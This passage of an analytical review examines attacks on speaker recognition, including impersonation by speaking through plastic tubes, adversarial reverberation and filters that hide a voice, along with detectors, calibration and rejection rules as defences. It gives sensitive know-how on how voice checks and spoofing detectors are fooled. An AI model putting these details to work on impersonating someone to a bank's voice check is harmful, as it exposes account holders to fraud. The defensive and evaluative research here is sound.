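| Compared with | Pipe 1 | Pipe 2 | Pipe 3 | Pipe 4 | Pipe 5 | Pipe 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
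| Other speakers | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

They conclude that the tube moves the speaker's embedding towards the victim's. Their comparison exaggerates this movement, because the victim is defined as the person the model chose, who is the one with the highest score. The highest of thousands of scores will be well above the average even if the tube hasn't moved the embedding towards anyone.

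The highest similarity expected by chance can be roughly estimated by treating embeddings as random directions. In 192 dimensions, the size of an ECAPA-TDNN embedding, cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of 1/√192, or 0.072. The highest of 7,205 such values is on average about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. With a mean of 0.08, that gives 0.35, which is within the range in the table. This does not show that the similarity is accidental, because real embeddings are not random directions and the model chose the victim by its output layer, not by comparing recordings. A proper control would measure the similarity between unaltered speech from people who are not enrolled and the speech of whomever the model names.

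*speechbrain.inference.speaker module*, by Rouhe, Plantinga and colleagues, documents a default verification threshold of 0.25 and uses the released ECAPA-TDNN model as its example. All six averages exceed this threshold, so a typical successful tube recording would also pass verification as the victim at the default setting.

The default threshold may be lenient. Idiap, a Swiss research institute, tested a pretrained SpeechBrain model. Its *VoxCeleb Dataset* reports an equal error rate of 1.0% at a threshold of −0.616 but does not define the score. If the score is the cosine distance with its sign reversed, the threshold corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.384. On average, pipes 1, 3 and 4 are above that, pipes 2 and 5 are about level with it, and pipe 6 is below. Since only 1% of genuine trials fall below this threshold, the tube recordings would be about as similar to their victims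 as the least similar genuine recordings are to their speakers.

Neither comparison gives a success rate for verification, because averages do not show how many recordings pass a threshold. The paper does not specify which model produced the embeddings, and if it was the x-vector network, SpeechBrain's thresholds do not apply. It also does not report how similar the tube recordings were to the same speaker's normal voice, which would show how much of the speaker's identity remained.

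Human listeners mostly did not hear the resemblance. Ahmed and colleagues recruited 151 people online to judge pairs of recordings. The listeners thought that a tube recording and a recording of its victim came from the same person in 16% of cases, compared with 44% for unaltered pairs that did come from the same person. They rated 63% of the tube recordings as unnatural, so they may have noticed the tube rather than compared the voices. Still, the result is more consistent with the tube changing features that matter to the model than with it producing a convincing imitation.

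### What the model's confidence adds

On ordinary recordings, the ECAPA-TDNN model's highest softmax score was usually much higher than its second highest. The gap was smaller on tube recordings, which Ahmed and colleagues attribute to the speech being out-of-distribution.

The smaller gap is consistent with the tube moving embeddings into regions that don't clearly belong to any speaker. But noise, a very short recording or a voice between two enrolled ones could also shrink the gap. The ordinary recordings were also an easy comparison, because the researchers selected only those that both models identified correctly.

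Softmax scores are an imperfect measure of unfamiliarity because they depend only on differences between speakers' scores. With three enrolled speakers, scores of 9, 2 and 1 give the top speaker a probability of 99.9%, and so do scores of −1, −8 and −9, even though every speaker is then a poor match. A recording can therefore be very unlike the training data and still receive a confident answer. The smaller gap also doesn't show whether pitch or envelope is responsible for it, since either could move an embedding towards a boundary.

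### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The simplest test of the pitch explanation would use the existing recordings. If the explanation is right, then among recordings made with the same pipe, the model should name the wrong speaker more often for those with larger shifts in estimated pitch. Using a single pipe would keep its other effects largely the same, although the positions of the harmonics relative to the pipe's resonance peaks would still differ.

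A stronger test would change pitch alone. Speech synthesis software can do this by separating the pitch of a recording from its envelope, then recombining the envelope with a different pitch. Researchers could shift the pitch by the amounts that CREPE measured and count how often the model's answer changes. They could also have people whisper through the tubes, since whispered speech has no pitch to estimate wrongly. Ordinary models recognise whispers poorly, so researchers would have to compare whispers through a tube with whispers without one.

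Several artificial filters could then take the envelope explanation apart:

- A short filter could have the pipe's average level in each mel band but no long ringing. Mean subtraction should remove most of its effect, so it should rarely change a name.
- An all-pass filter, which delays frequencies without changing their strength, could ring at the pipe's resonances while leaving the long-term spectrum intact.
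- A program that rebuilds speech from its harmonics could give each one the pipe's gain at its current frequency, without letting anything ring. This would keep the rapid changes in level that occur as the pitch moves.

An ordinary filter cannot produce a peak 2.5 Hz wide without long ringing. If only the rebuilt speech led the model to the same wrong names as the real pipe, the narrow peaks would be the main cause. If the all-pass filter also led to those names, smearing over time would be enough to cause the errors.

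Researchers would have to give the model a "none of these" option to measure how much the closed set contributes. They could test people who are not enrolled, with and without a tube, and choose the victims before making the recordings. They could also remove the victim from the list and rerun the model. If the next name scores almost as high, the first victim was probably the nearest of many poor matches. If no other name scores nearly as high, the tube did bring the voice close to that person's.

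## Acoustic filters built to keep a voice from being recognised

When someone gives a talk, the microphone and computer usually belong to other people. Whoever controls them can compute a speaker embedding (which security researchers call a voiceprint) from the recording and use it to recognise the speaker elsewhere. They can also clone the voice and try to pass a bank's voice check with it, and the speaker can't change their voice the way they could change a stolen password.

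Several programs alter a voice so that recognisers fail to match it while the words stay intelligible. They process the microphone's signal, so they offer no protection if an attacker controls the device and stores the unaltered sound. *Before the Mic* presents EchoMask, a structure of small hollow chambers that sits in front of the microphone and alters the voice before it is recorded, without power or software. Its developers assume an attacker who controls the recording equipment, collects long recordings over many sessions and knows how EchoMask works, but cannot remove it.

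### Why EchoMask disturbs a low band

EchoMask disturbs frequencies from about 300 to 700 Hz, around the first formant's average of 500 Hz. Distorting all frequencies would make the speaker hard to identify but also make the words hard to understand, so EchoMask's developers looked for a range that matters more for recognising speakers than for recognising words. They argue that the first formant carries much of a speaker's identity because it reflects the length and shape of the vocal tract, and that listeners get the words mainly from the second and third formants, the timing of the sounds and the context.

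The chambers resonate near the middle of that range. The developers model the gain in sound energy near the resonance frequency f₀ as

G(f) = A / ((f₀ − f)² + γ²),

where A depends on how strongly the chambers interact and γ on how quickly they lose energy. In a computer simulation, the gain reached about 73, or 19 decibels.

Mean subtraction should remove part of this effect. If the formula holds across the band and the gain falls to 1 at 300 and 700 Hz, the peak is about 47 Hz wide and its ringing decays by 60 decibels in about 0.05 seconds, only twice the length of a frame. But the harmonics of a voice are more than 47 Hz apart, so the gain changes with the pitch, as it does with a tube. This may be one reason EchoMask works on recognisers that subtract the mean, though the paper does not discuss normalisation.

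### A moving speaker and a changing filter

When speakers turn their heads, sound reaches the chambers from a different direction. In simulation, the gain of a single unit fell to about half when the speaker faced 90 degrees away from the microphone. The final design combines several units that face different ways, so the gain stays high at all the simulated angles.

With enough speech, an opponent could also estimate C(f) for a fixed filter and divide it out of the spectrum. This is easier when the filter strengthens a band than when it weakens one, because strengthening does not push the voice below the noise. The developers therefore let the response vary. A loose part inside the structure shifts as the user moves, which changes the size of a cavity and so its resonance frequency. An opponent would have to keep re-estimating the filter.

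The resonance can't move far, because it has to stay in the band that disturbs recognition. The variation also depends on the microphone moving, as a handheld one does with the speaker, and a microphone on a table stand may hardly move.

### How well EchoMask worked

Sixteen volunteers read a 650-word text aloud, which took about seven minutes. Most of the tests were in a meeting room, with EchoMask on four conventional microphones and four smartphones. The developers used five recognisers: a commercial service from the Chinese company iFlytek, ECAPA-TDNN, an x-vector network and two older statistical systems. They compared protected speech with the original voice and counted a mismatch whenever the similarity was below 0.25. Each combination of device and condition had 30 trials.

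The mismatch rate, averaged over the recognisers, was above 95% for all eight devices. It was also above 95% for men and for people aged 40 or older, and above 90% for women and younger people. It stayed above 90% when users walked at up to 2.5 metres per second and in winds of up to 6 metres per second.

The words remained intelligible. Google's speech recognition transcribed more than 95% of them correctly, and listeners gave the protected speech average ratings above 4 out of 5 for intelligibility, clarity and naturalness. (The paper puts the number of listeners at 50 in one place and 10 in another.)

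The paper does not report how often the recognisers failed without EchoMask, but an experiment on head movement gives some idea. With a single unit and the speaker turned 90 degrees away, the mismatch rate was only about 30%, so the room and the microphones alone probably cause far fewer mismatches than EchoMask does. The same result suggests that the protection is fragile, because about 70% of the trials matched again when the simulated gain had only halved. An opponent who undid half of the gain might achieve a similar match rate.

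The noise results add little. The mismatch rate rose above 97% with white noise at 75 decibels, but the volunteers spoke at about 70 decibels, and noise that loud would probably make most recognisers fail by itself. It is also unclear how one threshold could suit all five recognisers. SpeechBrain uses 0.25 as its default for cosine similarity, but PLDA, which one of the statistical systems uses, produces scores on a different scale.

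The developers assume an opponent who knows the design, but they do not report the most important test, which is an attempt to compensate for the filter or to retrain a recogniser on filtered speech. To check that the filter's response changes, they played the same recording three times while moving the microphone slightly. The spectrograms differed, and the resonance frequency varied a little. This is evidence that the response changes, but it does not rule out an opponent tracking the changes. Moving a microphone also alters a spectrogram somewhat even if the filter has no loose part. A retrained network might not need to estimate the filter at all, since augmentation can teach a model to tolerate many variants of a channel. The developers suggest electrically tuned chambers as future work for stronger protection against adaptive opponents.

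They also did not compare protected recordings with each other, as someone might do to check whether the same person spoke at two meetings. In the Helsinki study of face coverings, recognition worked best when people wore the same covering both times. Two protected recordings may likewise match each other more often than they match unprotected speech.

### Where in the spectrum identity lies

Independent studies only partly support the choice of band. *Speech and Speaker Recognition from Raw Waveform with SincNet* (2018) describes a network that learns its own frequency filters. After the network was trained to recognise speakers, one of the ranges where its filters concentrated was around 500 Hz, which fits the first formant.

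In *Learnable Frequency Filters for Speech Feature Extraction in Speaker Verification* (2022), 64 learned filters became narrower than mel filters, but their centre frequencies stayed close to the mel scale. The band from 300 to 700 Hz takes up about 13% of the range up to 8,000 Hz on that scale, compared with 5% in hertz, so it contains only eight or nine of the 64 filters.

A more direct test is to remove parts of the spectrum, as Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) did in *Where Does Timbre Hide?* with 20 Mandarin speakers and a verification model based on WavLM. The model performed about as well without the content below 1,000 Hz as with it, and became much worse only when the cutoff rose above 1,000 to 2,000 Hz. In a separate test, a small classifier had to identify 100 English speakers from one frequency band at a time. It was right 92.1% of the time with the band from 1 to 4 kHz, 89.3%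 with 4 to 8 kHz, and 50.1% with 20 to 24 kHz, which is above the range of most adults' hearing. Guessing would be right 1% of the time.

Human listeners depended more on the lower frequencies. Forty-five people rated how similar the voices in pairs of recordings sounded, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Recordings in the pair | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Same speaker, all frequencies | 4.44 |
| Same speaker, below 8 kHz | 4.45 |
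| Same speaker, below 4 kHz | 3.81 |
| Same speaker, 1 to 4 kHz | 2.92 |
| Same speaker, above 8 kHz | 1.24 |
| Different speakers, all frequencies | 2.29 |

When speech was limited to 4 kHz, removing everything below 1 kHz lowered the rating by 0.9 points. Low frequencies therefore seem to help people recognise a voice, although speech without them also sounds less natural.

Zhou and colleagues also combined one speaker's spectral envelope with another's pitch. With ECAPA-TDNN, 79.3% of the original same-speaker similarity remained when the envelope was kept, but only 26.2% when the pitch was kept. This supports EchoMask's focus on formants, though not on the first formant alone. It also makes pitch less likely to be the main cause of the errors that tubes produce.

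The frequencies that appear to identify a speaker depend partly on the recogniser. *Speaker Recognition for Children's Speech* (2016) reports equal error rates between 10% and 37% for older statistical models that used one narrow band at a time. The range from 630 to 3,800 Hz, which contains formants, gave less information about the speaker than expected, apparently because differences between speech sounds masked differences between speakers. Another classifier extracted more speaker information from the same range. Earlier work had found similar frequency regions in adult speech.

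An opponent who controls the microphone may also be able to record frequencies that ordinary systems discard. *SuperVoice* (2022) describes a system that used frequencies above 8 kHz and reached an equal error rate of 0.58%, compared with 4.17% for the best existing model on the same recordings. The two systems also differ in design, so the extra frequencies may not account for the whole improvement.

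These studies contradict the idea that identity lies mainly in the low band, but they don't contradict EchoMask's results. A recogniser that uses the whole spectrum can fail when one band is distorted, even if the other bands still contain enough information to identify the speaker. The WavLM result suggests that a recogniser that ignored everything below 1,000 Hz in both recordings might lose little accuracy.

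The claim about words has better support, because speech recognition worked well with the low band disturbed. But the developers did not test the same disturbance in a higher band, so it is unknown whether the low band is a particularly good choice or whether a strong resonance elsewhere would also confuse speaker recognisers and leave the words intact.

### Hiding changes in computed reverberation

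A program can alter a voice by convolving it with an impulse response designed to mislead a speaker recognition model. The effect can sound like ordinary reverberation.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *AdvReverb*, used this method for impersonation and tried to keep listeners from noticing the tampering. Their program gives each short stretch of speech, roughly each speech sound, its own acoustic response, whereas a room with nothing moving in it has the same response throughout. They tested it on 1,200 VoxCeleb recordings and an ECAPA-TDNN model whose parameters they knew. The model identified 97% of the altered recordings as the chosen target.

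This result is for audio files fed directly into the model. Chen and colleagues also played altered recordings through a loudspeaker half a metre away, but only to human listeners, who found them hard to tell from normal reverberation. Chen and colleagues report no test of the model on recordings played back in a room.

There is reason to doubt that the effect would survive playback in a real room. The altered responses differ from natural ones mostly in their late, quiet part, which contributes most to the attack's success, and a real room would add its own late reverberation. According to *AS2T* (2022), a study of other attacks on speaker recognition, reverberation can make the sound at the microphone very different from what the loudspeaker played. Reverberation also differs from room to room, so a signal computed for one room may fail in another.

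*ClearMask* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program designed to protect privacy, but against voice cloning. It removes a few frequencies from a recording, changes its general texture and adds a computed reverberation of at most 30 milliseconds. LiveMask, a version for calls and online meetings, does not change the texture.

To test the program, they cloned the voices of 100 people from protected and unprotected recordings and checked whether ECAPA-TDNN accepted the clones as the original speakers. With three open-source cloning models, ECAPA-TDNN rejected 4% to 11% of the clones made from unprotected speech and at least 99.8% of those made from protected speech. With two commercial cloning services, the figures were at most 1% and at least 98.3%. When reverberation was the only protection, ECAPA-TDNN rejected 84% to 95% of the clones made with the open-source models.

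These figures do not show whether a recogniser would still identify the speaker from the protected recording itself, because a cloning model might magnify a small change in the voice. ClearMask scored 0.65 and LiveMask 0.59 on an automatic measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1. The paper reports no word accuracy to compare with EchoMask's.

Unlike EchoMask's developers, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could undo the protection. Four standard signal-processing methods failed to restore the voice well enough for successful cloning. An attacker who knew the method but not the exact response also failed to do so by trying to remove the reverberation. The researchers then tried training a cloning model on altered speech, but this took 150 times as long as usual, and they give no results for it.

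ClearMask's tests did not include playback in a room either. This hardly matters for a video posted online, because the program alters the file before anyone else receives it. In a lecture hall, however, the speaker's live voice reaches the microphone before any program can change it.

### Evasion and impersonation as tasks

EchoMask and AdvReverb have similar success rates, but impersonation is a harder task than evasion because it has to move the voice towards one particular target, while evasion can move it in any direction away from the speaker's stored embedding.

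In 192 dimensions, a random direction has a cosine of at least 0.25 with a given stored embedding about once in 4,000 times. A filter that gave a voice an embedding in a random direction would therefore almost always hide the speaker at that threshold, but would hardly ever make them pass as a chosen person. Real embeddings are not random, so the actual odds are probably less extreme.

This is why evasion needs less knowledge than impersonation. The same EchoMask structure works for different speakers and recognisers, without access to any of them. Chen and colleagues needed either the model's parameters or thousands of queries, and the tube attack needed a separate search for each target. Full access to a model can make up for much of the difference. Shamsabadi and colleagues achieved both evasion and impersonation by digitally altering recordings, but they tested only one model and left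 others to future work.

Privacy is also more demanding because the evasion has to work every time. An eavesdropper could cut a seven-minute talk into 14 half-minute pieces and check each one. If each piece had an independent 95% chance of a mismatch, the chance of at least one match would be 51%. Pieces of the same talk are not independent, so the real figure could be lower, but a 95% mismatch rate still protects less than it seems to.

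A hidden speaker may also be mistaken for someone else, and a threshold does not fully prevent this in a large database. If each voice has a one in 4,000 chance of matching by accident, a database of 7,205 voices would produce about 1.8 accidental matches on average.

### The same filter on a call to the bank

If a customer left EchoMask on their phone while calling their bank, the bank would receive the same altered voice as an eavesdropper. At the same threshold, the mismatch rate of over 95% would become the bank's false rejection rate. Lowering the threshold enough to accept the customer would also let in more impostors.

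An honest customer can take the structure off to be recognised. But some legitimate systems have to recognise people who don't want to be identified, for example when a bank checks callers against recordings of known fraudsters or an investigator compares a suspect's voice with a threatening call. EchoMask's developers acknowledge that voice anonymisation can be used in ways they don't intend.

Customers could enrol with the filter in place, but this would help only if the filter changed their voices in much the same way on the next call, and EchoMask deliberately varies its effect. Training recognisers on filtered speech might work better, but if that let the bank recognise its customers through EchoMask, eavesdroppers could use the same method to recognise them without their consent.

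## Detecting or rejecting speech from an unfamiliar channel

A bank that cannot recognise a caller's voice through a filter may still be able to detect the filter and ask for other proof of identity. A separate spoofing detector might do this, or the recognition system itself might flag the recording as unlike its training data.

### What spoofing detectors look for

Much of the research on spoofing detection uses recordings from ASVspoof, a series of public challenges. Ahmed and colleagues tested detectors for two of its tasks. The physical access task is to tell live speech from recordings replayed through a loudspeaker, and the logical access task is to tell it from speech that a computer synthesised or converted from another voice. Developers train the detectors on labelled examples, so a detector learns whichever traces of loudspeakers or synthesisers separate live from spoofed speech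 in those examples.

Void, another detector in the study, uses 97 measurements of the spectrum. It relies on the assumption that live speech has more power at low frequencies than at high ones, while artificial speech spreads its power more evenly.

A person speaking through a tube is live, so a detector that labels the speech as live is correct. However, that label is not evidence that the voice reached the microphone unaltered.

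### Five detectors tested on tube speech

Two of the five detectors are small convolutional networks with the same design, one trained on synthetic speech and the other on replayed speech. The remaining three feed Void's measurements into different classifiers. The test recordings came from 12 of the live participants in the tube experiment, who had read the same sentences with and without pipes.

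Ahmed and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it accepted all the speech without a pipe, then measured how much of the tube speech it accepted. They did this with the pretrained detectors, after retraining them on VoxCeleb speech played through all six pipes, and after retraining them without the three pipes that the participants used. The table also gives equal error rates (EER) for telling tube speech from normal speech.

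| Detector | Pretrained: EER | Pretrained: tube speech accepted | Retrained: EER | Retrained: tube speech accepted | Test pipes left out: EER | Test pipes left out: tube speech accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis detector | 29.59% | 76.67% | 6.25% | 19.21% | 8.54% | 22.30% |
| Replay detector | 31.33% | 98.9% | 7.87% | 33.94% | 14.54% | 67.81% |
| Void, support vector machine | 62.12% | 97.70% | 36.70% | 91.64% | 48.3% | 96.12% |
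| Void, five-layer network | 35.39% | 91.88% | 26.12% | 86.61% | 39.1% | 92.55% |
| Void, small convolutional network | 32.91% | 93% | 27.03% | 91% | 27.64% | 92.55% |

Even the best pretrained detector accepted more than three quarters of the tube speech. Its error rate was about 30%, compared with 9.26% on the synthetic speech of the ASVspoof test set. One version of Void did worse than guessing, so it tended to rate tube speech as more live than normal speech. The pipes may have strengthened the low frequencies that Void uses as a sign of a live voice.

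Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the pretrained detectors could not distinguish speech with a tube from speech without one. However, four of the equal error rates are around 30% to 35%, which is a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Requiring a detector to accept all normal speech is severe, because the normal recording with the lowest score then sets the threshold. The retrained synthesis detector accepted 19.21% of tube speech under this requirement, but would have accepted only 6.25% if the threshold had been set to reject 6.25% of normal speech.

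Retraining greatly improved the synthesis and replay detectors, even though all the tube speech in their training data was played from a phone, not spoken by a live person. None of the test speech came from a loudspeaker, so the detectors must have learned something about the tubes themselves.

### Pipes missing from the training data

Leaving the test pipes out of training only slightly raised the share of tube speech that the synthesis detector accepted, from 19.21% to 22.30%. The replay detector's share doubled, from 33.94% to 67.81%, which tests on only the training pipes would not have revealed. Ahmed and colleagues put the increases at 2% to 85%, which fits the equal error rates but not this doubling. The two networks have the same design, so the difference between them probably comes from their earlier training.

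Part of the increase may come from having less training data rather than from unfamiliar pipes. Leaving out three of six pipes removes about half of the tube recordings, and a detector trained on fewer examples may do worse on any pipe. A fairer comparison would keep the number of training recordings the same.

However, this was an easy test of generalisation, because all six pipes were straight plastic tubes with evenly spaced resonances that differed only in length and width. A cup, a box or a pair of hands has a different pattern of resonances. Ahmed and colleagues point out that an attacker can switch to an object that filters speech differently, and that the defender cannot predict which one. The synthesis detector's result shows that a network can generalise from some pipes to others, but nobody seems to have tested whether it would also detect speech through a cup.

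The tests also don't establish how many false alarms the detector would raise in ordinary use, because the normal speech came from the same participants in the same set-up, without a pipe. A bank's customers call from stairwells and cars or on speakerphone, and a detector that has learned to flag strong resonances might reject some of them.

Callers can also try again. If a detector accepts 22.30% of tube speech and three attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past it is 53%. The real figure is probably lower because the same voice and pipe would tend to fail repeatedly, and the recogniser would still have to mistake the caller for the intended person. A limit on attempts is easy to add to any detector.

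### What listeners noticed

A bank employee who listens to the call might notice what a detector misses. In Ahmed and colleagues' online listening study, each participant heard ten pairs of recordings. Three pairs contained two clean recordings of one person, three contained clean recordings of two people of the same sex, and three combined a tube recording with a recording of the victim. The tenth pair contained the same recording twice, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed to recognise it as one speaker.

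Participants judged most of the tube recordings unnatural and only 14% natural. They were much less reliable at judging identity. When two clean recordings came from the same person, participants answered "different speakers" as often as "same speaker" (44% each). They did not know the voices, and people find unfamiliar voices hard to match.

Ahmed and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but the participants did hear some differences between voices. They answered "same speaker" for 44% of genuine pairs but for at most 11% of the clean pairs from two people, since they correctly answered "different speakers" for 89% of those. They leaned towards "different speakers", and an employee with the same tendency would turn away a large share of genuine customers.

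Listeners would therefore be more useful for noticing an odd sound than for confirming who is speaking. Their ability to notice odd sounds is also of limited use, because a telephone line can make ordinary speech sound unnatural, and the study did not use telephone calls.

### Low confidence and unreliable recordings

The recogniser itself can also reject a recording. In closed-set identification, it could return no name when the best score is low or barely above the second best. Ahmed and colleagues suggest training models to do this, since the gap between the top two scores was smaller for tube speech, but they did not test a rejection rule.

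In verification, an operator could raise the threshold to stop many of the successful tube recordings, which were on average only moderately similar to their victims' voices. But a higher threshold would also reject genuine customers whose scores a bad line has lowered to the same range. A separate measure of how far to trust a recording would be more useful, because it could distinguish a poor match from a recording that the model cannot score reliably.

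Bousquet and Rouvier (2026), in *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems*, estimate a recording's reliability from the recogniser's training speakers. They first measure how well the trained network fits each of these speakers. For a new recording, the network usually assigns most of its probability to a few training speakers who resemble the new voice. If the network fitted those speakers poorly, the recording counts as less reliable. A pair of recordings takes the lower of its two reliability values, since one bad recording is enough to spoil the comparison.

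The measure predicted errors fairly well. On the public evaluation CommonBench, a network trained on VoxCeleb2 had an equal error rate of 3.46% overall, 1.27% for the most reliable tenth of the pairs, and 6.35% for the least reliable tenth.

Bousquet and Rouvier use the measure to weight the scores of several recognisers, not to reject recordings, and their figures suggest that rejection would discard mostly correct decisions. The error rate on the least reliable tenth of pairs was 6.35%, so an operator who refused to decide on them would lose correct decisions on about 94% of them. Low reliability mainly distorted the scores of same-speaker pairs and changed those of different-speaker pairs little. A rejection rule would therefore prevent some wrong refusals of genuine speakers, but might do little against impostors.

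An estimate of reliability can itself fail on an unfamiliar channel. *Towards Robust Uncertainty-Aware Speaker Modeling* (2026) describes a method that realigns a model's uncertainty estimates for a new kind of recording with those for its training data. This improved the estimates, but it requires knowing how the estimates are distributed in the new conditions, and a single call through an unknown object is not enough to learn that.

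### Calibration that takes the conditions into account

Calibration converts a score s into a log-likelihood ratio for one speaker against two, the quantity that PLDA also estimates:

ℓ = α · s + β.

If ℓ is accurate, the threshold follows from the costs and the expected share of genuine callers, and the operator does not need a new one for each channel:

accept if ℓ ≥ log(C_fa / C_miss) − log(P_tar / (1 − P_tar)).

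With equal costs and nineteen impostors for each genuine caller, the threshold is log 19, or about 2.9.

The right α and β depend on the channel. In the earlier invented example, scores on a familiar channel followed bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.10, averaging 0.60 for genuine speakers and 0.10 for impostors. These curves give α = 50 and β = −17.5. A score of 0.30 then gives ℓ = −2.5, so the score is about 12 times as probable if the recordings come from two speakers as if they come from one. On the channel that lowers all scores by 0.30, α is still 50 but the right β is −2.5. The same score then gives ℓ = 12.5, which is very strong evidence for one speaker.

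The 2021 backend of Ferrer and colleagues, described earlier, sets α and β for each pair according to the recording conditions. If z₁ and z₂ each hold the six numbers that describe one recording's conditions, then

β = 2 z₁ᵀΛz₂ + z₁ᵀΓz₁ + z₂ᵀΓz₂ + (z₁ + z₂)ᵀc + k,

and α has the same form with its own parameters. The first term depends on the combination of the two conditions, which matters when someone enrols over one channel and calls over another. A similar stage adjusts for the length of the speech. Training sets Λ, Γ, c and k together with the rest of the backend, using only speaker and session labels.

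The cost of likelihood ratio (Cllr) is 0 for a perfect system and 1 for one that always considers one speaker and two speakers equally probable. Confident wrong answers can raise it above 1. The new backend reduced Cllr by up to 85% compared with standard PLDA and a single calibration. Unlike the standard backend, it kept Cllr below 1 on every test set.

During training, calibration for unfamiliar conditions changed drastically from one small batch of data to the next, although the results for familiar conditions were stable. Ferrer and colleagues therefore chose the final version partly by its results on two datasets with conditions that the training data lacked. When they chose by familiar conditions alone, calibration on those two datasets was extremely poor. They acknowledge that no training set can cover every condition.

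Adjusting to the channel can cause harm if the system misjudges it. In the example, an average impostor on the familiar channel scores 0.10, which gives ℓ = −12.5 with the right β. If the system mistook the channel for the one that lowers scores, it would use β = −2.5 and get ℓ = +2.5. The impostor would then look 12 times as likely to be the customer as not, before accounting for the number of impostors. Tests with tube speech would show whether a hollow object can cause this confusion, but the 2021 experiments did not include such tests.

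### Declining to decide

A system can avoid such guesses by refusing to calibrate a score when it has no comparable recordings. Ferrer, Nandwana and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Fail-Safe Speaker Recognition*, added this option to a method called trial-based calibration, which fits a new α and β for every pair:

1. The system searches a collection of labelled recordings for some made under conditions like those of the enrolment recording, and for others like the test recording.
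2. It pairs the two groups with each other and counts the pairs that come from one speaker.
3. With at least 20 such pairs, it fits α and β to the scores of all the pairs and applies them to the new score.
4. With fewer, it rejects the trial and gives no answer.

The search has to measure how similar recordings are regardless of the voice. The researchers therefore trained a PLDA model to determine whether two recordings come from the same conditions, using 428 combinations of factors such as microphone, language and type of degradation.

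The researchers tested the method on men's speech in seven sets, including telephone calls, interviews, and interviews with added reverberation, babble or a mobile codec. The system rejected 16% of trials when the collection contained matching recordings and 82% when the researchers removed them. A bank would want this behaviour for an unfamiliar object, and the system needs only examples of acceptable conditions, not a list of suspicious filters.

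The 82% is an average, and the system failed seriously in some conditions. For clean interviews in Australian English, it rejected only 13% of trials after its matching data was removed, although Cllr was more than double its value with that data. For Arabic speech recorded through studio microphones, in a collection from the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), it rejected 17% of trials and calibrated the rest very badly. Across all the FBI conditions, it rejected 29% of trials when the calibration data came from other collections.

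Ferrer and colleagues suspect that the similarity model treated unfamiliar conditions as familiar because it had learned mostly from degraded recordings and too little from clean ones. The same error could occur with speech through a tube. The model can respond only to differences that appear in the embeddings and that it learned to detect in training.

Rejection makes particular sense in forensic work, where a badly wrong likelihood ratio could help convict someone. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* argues that a method's fitness for a case must be judged by testing it under conditions like those of the case's recordings. If such tests are impossible, it is better to report no result than a precise number with no basis.

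The experiments used i-vector systems, one of them with features from a neural network. No published test from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tried this reject option, or any other, on speech through tubes.

### Training on resonant filters

Developers could instead train the recogniser to tolerate tubes. They would apply computed filters with many different resonances to the training recordings and keep the speaker labels, as they already do with simulated rooms. If this worked, the system would still recognise a customer with a hand in front of their mouth. It would also not mistake an attacker speaking through a tube for the victim, because the attacker's speech would score low against the victim's voice. The system would then refuse access without having to detect the tube.

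Closed-set identification would still need a way to answer "none of these", even if the network removed the tube's effect perfectly.

Nobody can list every filter, but training on randomly chosen peaks of various widths and spacings might teach a network to tolerate resonances in general. The detector results are mixed evidence, since one network performed well on new pipes and the other did not. The computed filters are also imperfect models of real pipes. A convincing test would use real objects and leave whole types of object out of the training data, for example by training on pipes and testing on cups and hands.

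Too much tolerance of unfamiliar resonances could make the recogniser less accurate for everyone, because formants are resonances too. Developers would also have to check its error rate on ordinary speech.

Trying such filters in a small correction network like that of Kim and colleagues would take less work, because the recogniser stays unchanged, but that network's gains on other degradations were small.

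### How many genuine callers a strict rule turns away

A rejection rule affects far more honest callers than attackers because honest callers far outnumber them. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 genuine calls a day, 400 of them from people in masks or scarves and 600 over poor microphones. All the numbers in this example are assumptions.

| Genuine callers | Calls | Turned away by a lenient rule | Turned away by a strict rule |
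|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conditions | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) | 180 (2%) |
| Mask or scarf | 400 | 20 (5%) | 80 (20%) |
| Poor microphone | 600 | 60 (10%) | 300 (50%) |
| All | 10,000 | 125 | 560 |

If five attackers also call through tubes, the lenient rule might stop two of them and the strict rule four. The strict rule would then stop two more attacks but turn away 435 more customers. An employee who reviews the rejected calls would find about 140 honest callers for each attacker.

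People with masks or poor microphones make 10% of the genuine calls but account for 68% of the strict rule's rejections. Someone with a bad telephone may be turned away every time they call, which an average rejection rate does not show.

The true rates for such callers are unknown. The Helsinki study found that surgical masks hardly affected recognition, so a good rule might accept nearly all wearers. The figures for other speech are less reassuring. With its threshold set at the equal error rate for pipes left out of training, the synthesis detector would reject 8.54% of normal speech. Trial-based calibration rejected 16% of trials even with matching data, but most of those trials compared different speakers, so the share of genuine callers rejected could be higher or lower.

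### Other sensors and second factors

Ahmed and colleagues list several defences that use more than the sound of the voice, including magnetometers that detect a loudspeaker, radar that tracks facial movement, and pairs of microphones that locate the source of a sound. A magnetometer would not detect someone speaking through a tube, because there is no loudspeaker. Radar may not help either, because a live person is talking. Two microphones might reveal that the sound comes from the end of a pipe instead of a mouth, and a camera would show the pipe, but neither defence seems to have been tried on this attack. On an ordinary telephone call, the bank receives only the sound and the caller controls the device.

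A second factor, such as a PIN or a one-time code that the bank sends to a registered phone, does not depend on the acoustic channel. An attacker who passes the voice check by speaking through a tube would still need the PIN or code. The second factor also makes false rejection less disruptive, since a customer who is wearing a mask or using a bad microphone can use it to continue the call.

The fallback has to be at least as secure as the voice check it replaces. If rejected callers only have to give their date of birth, an attacker who knows a customer's birthday can get in without sounding like the customer, by using any object that makes the system reject the voice.
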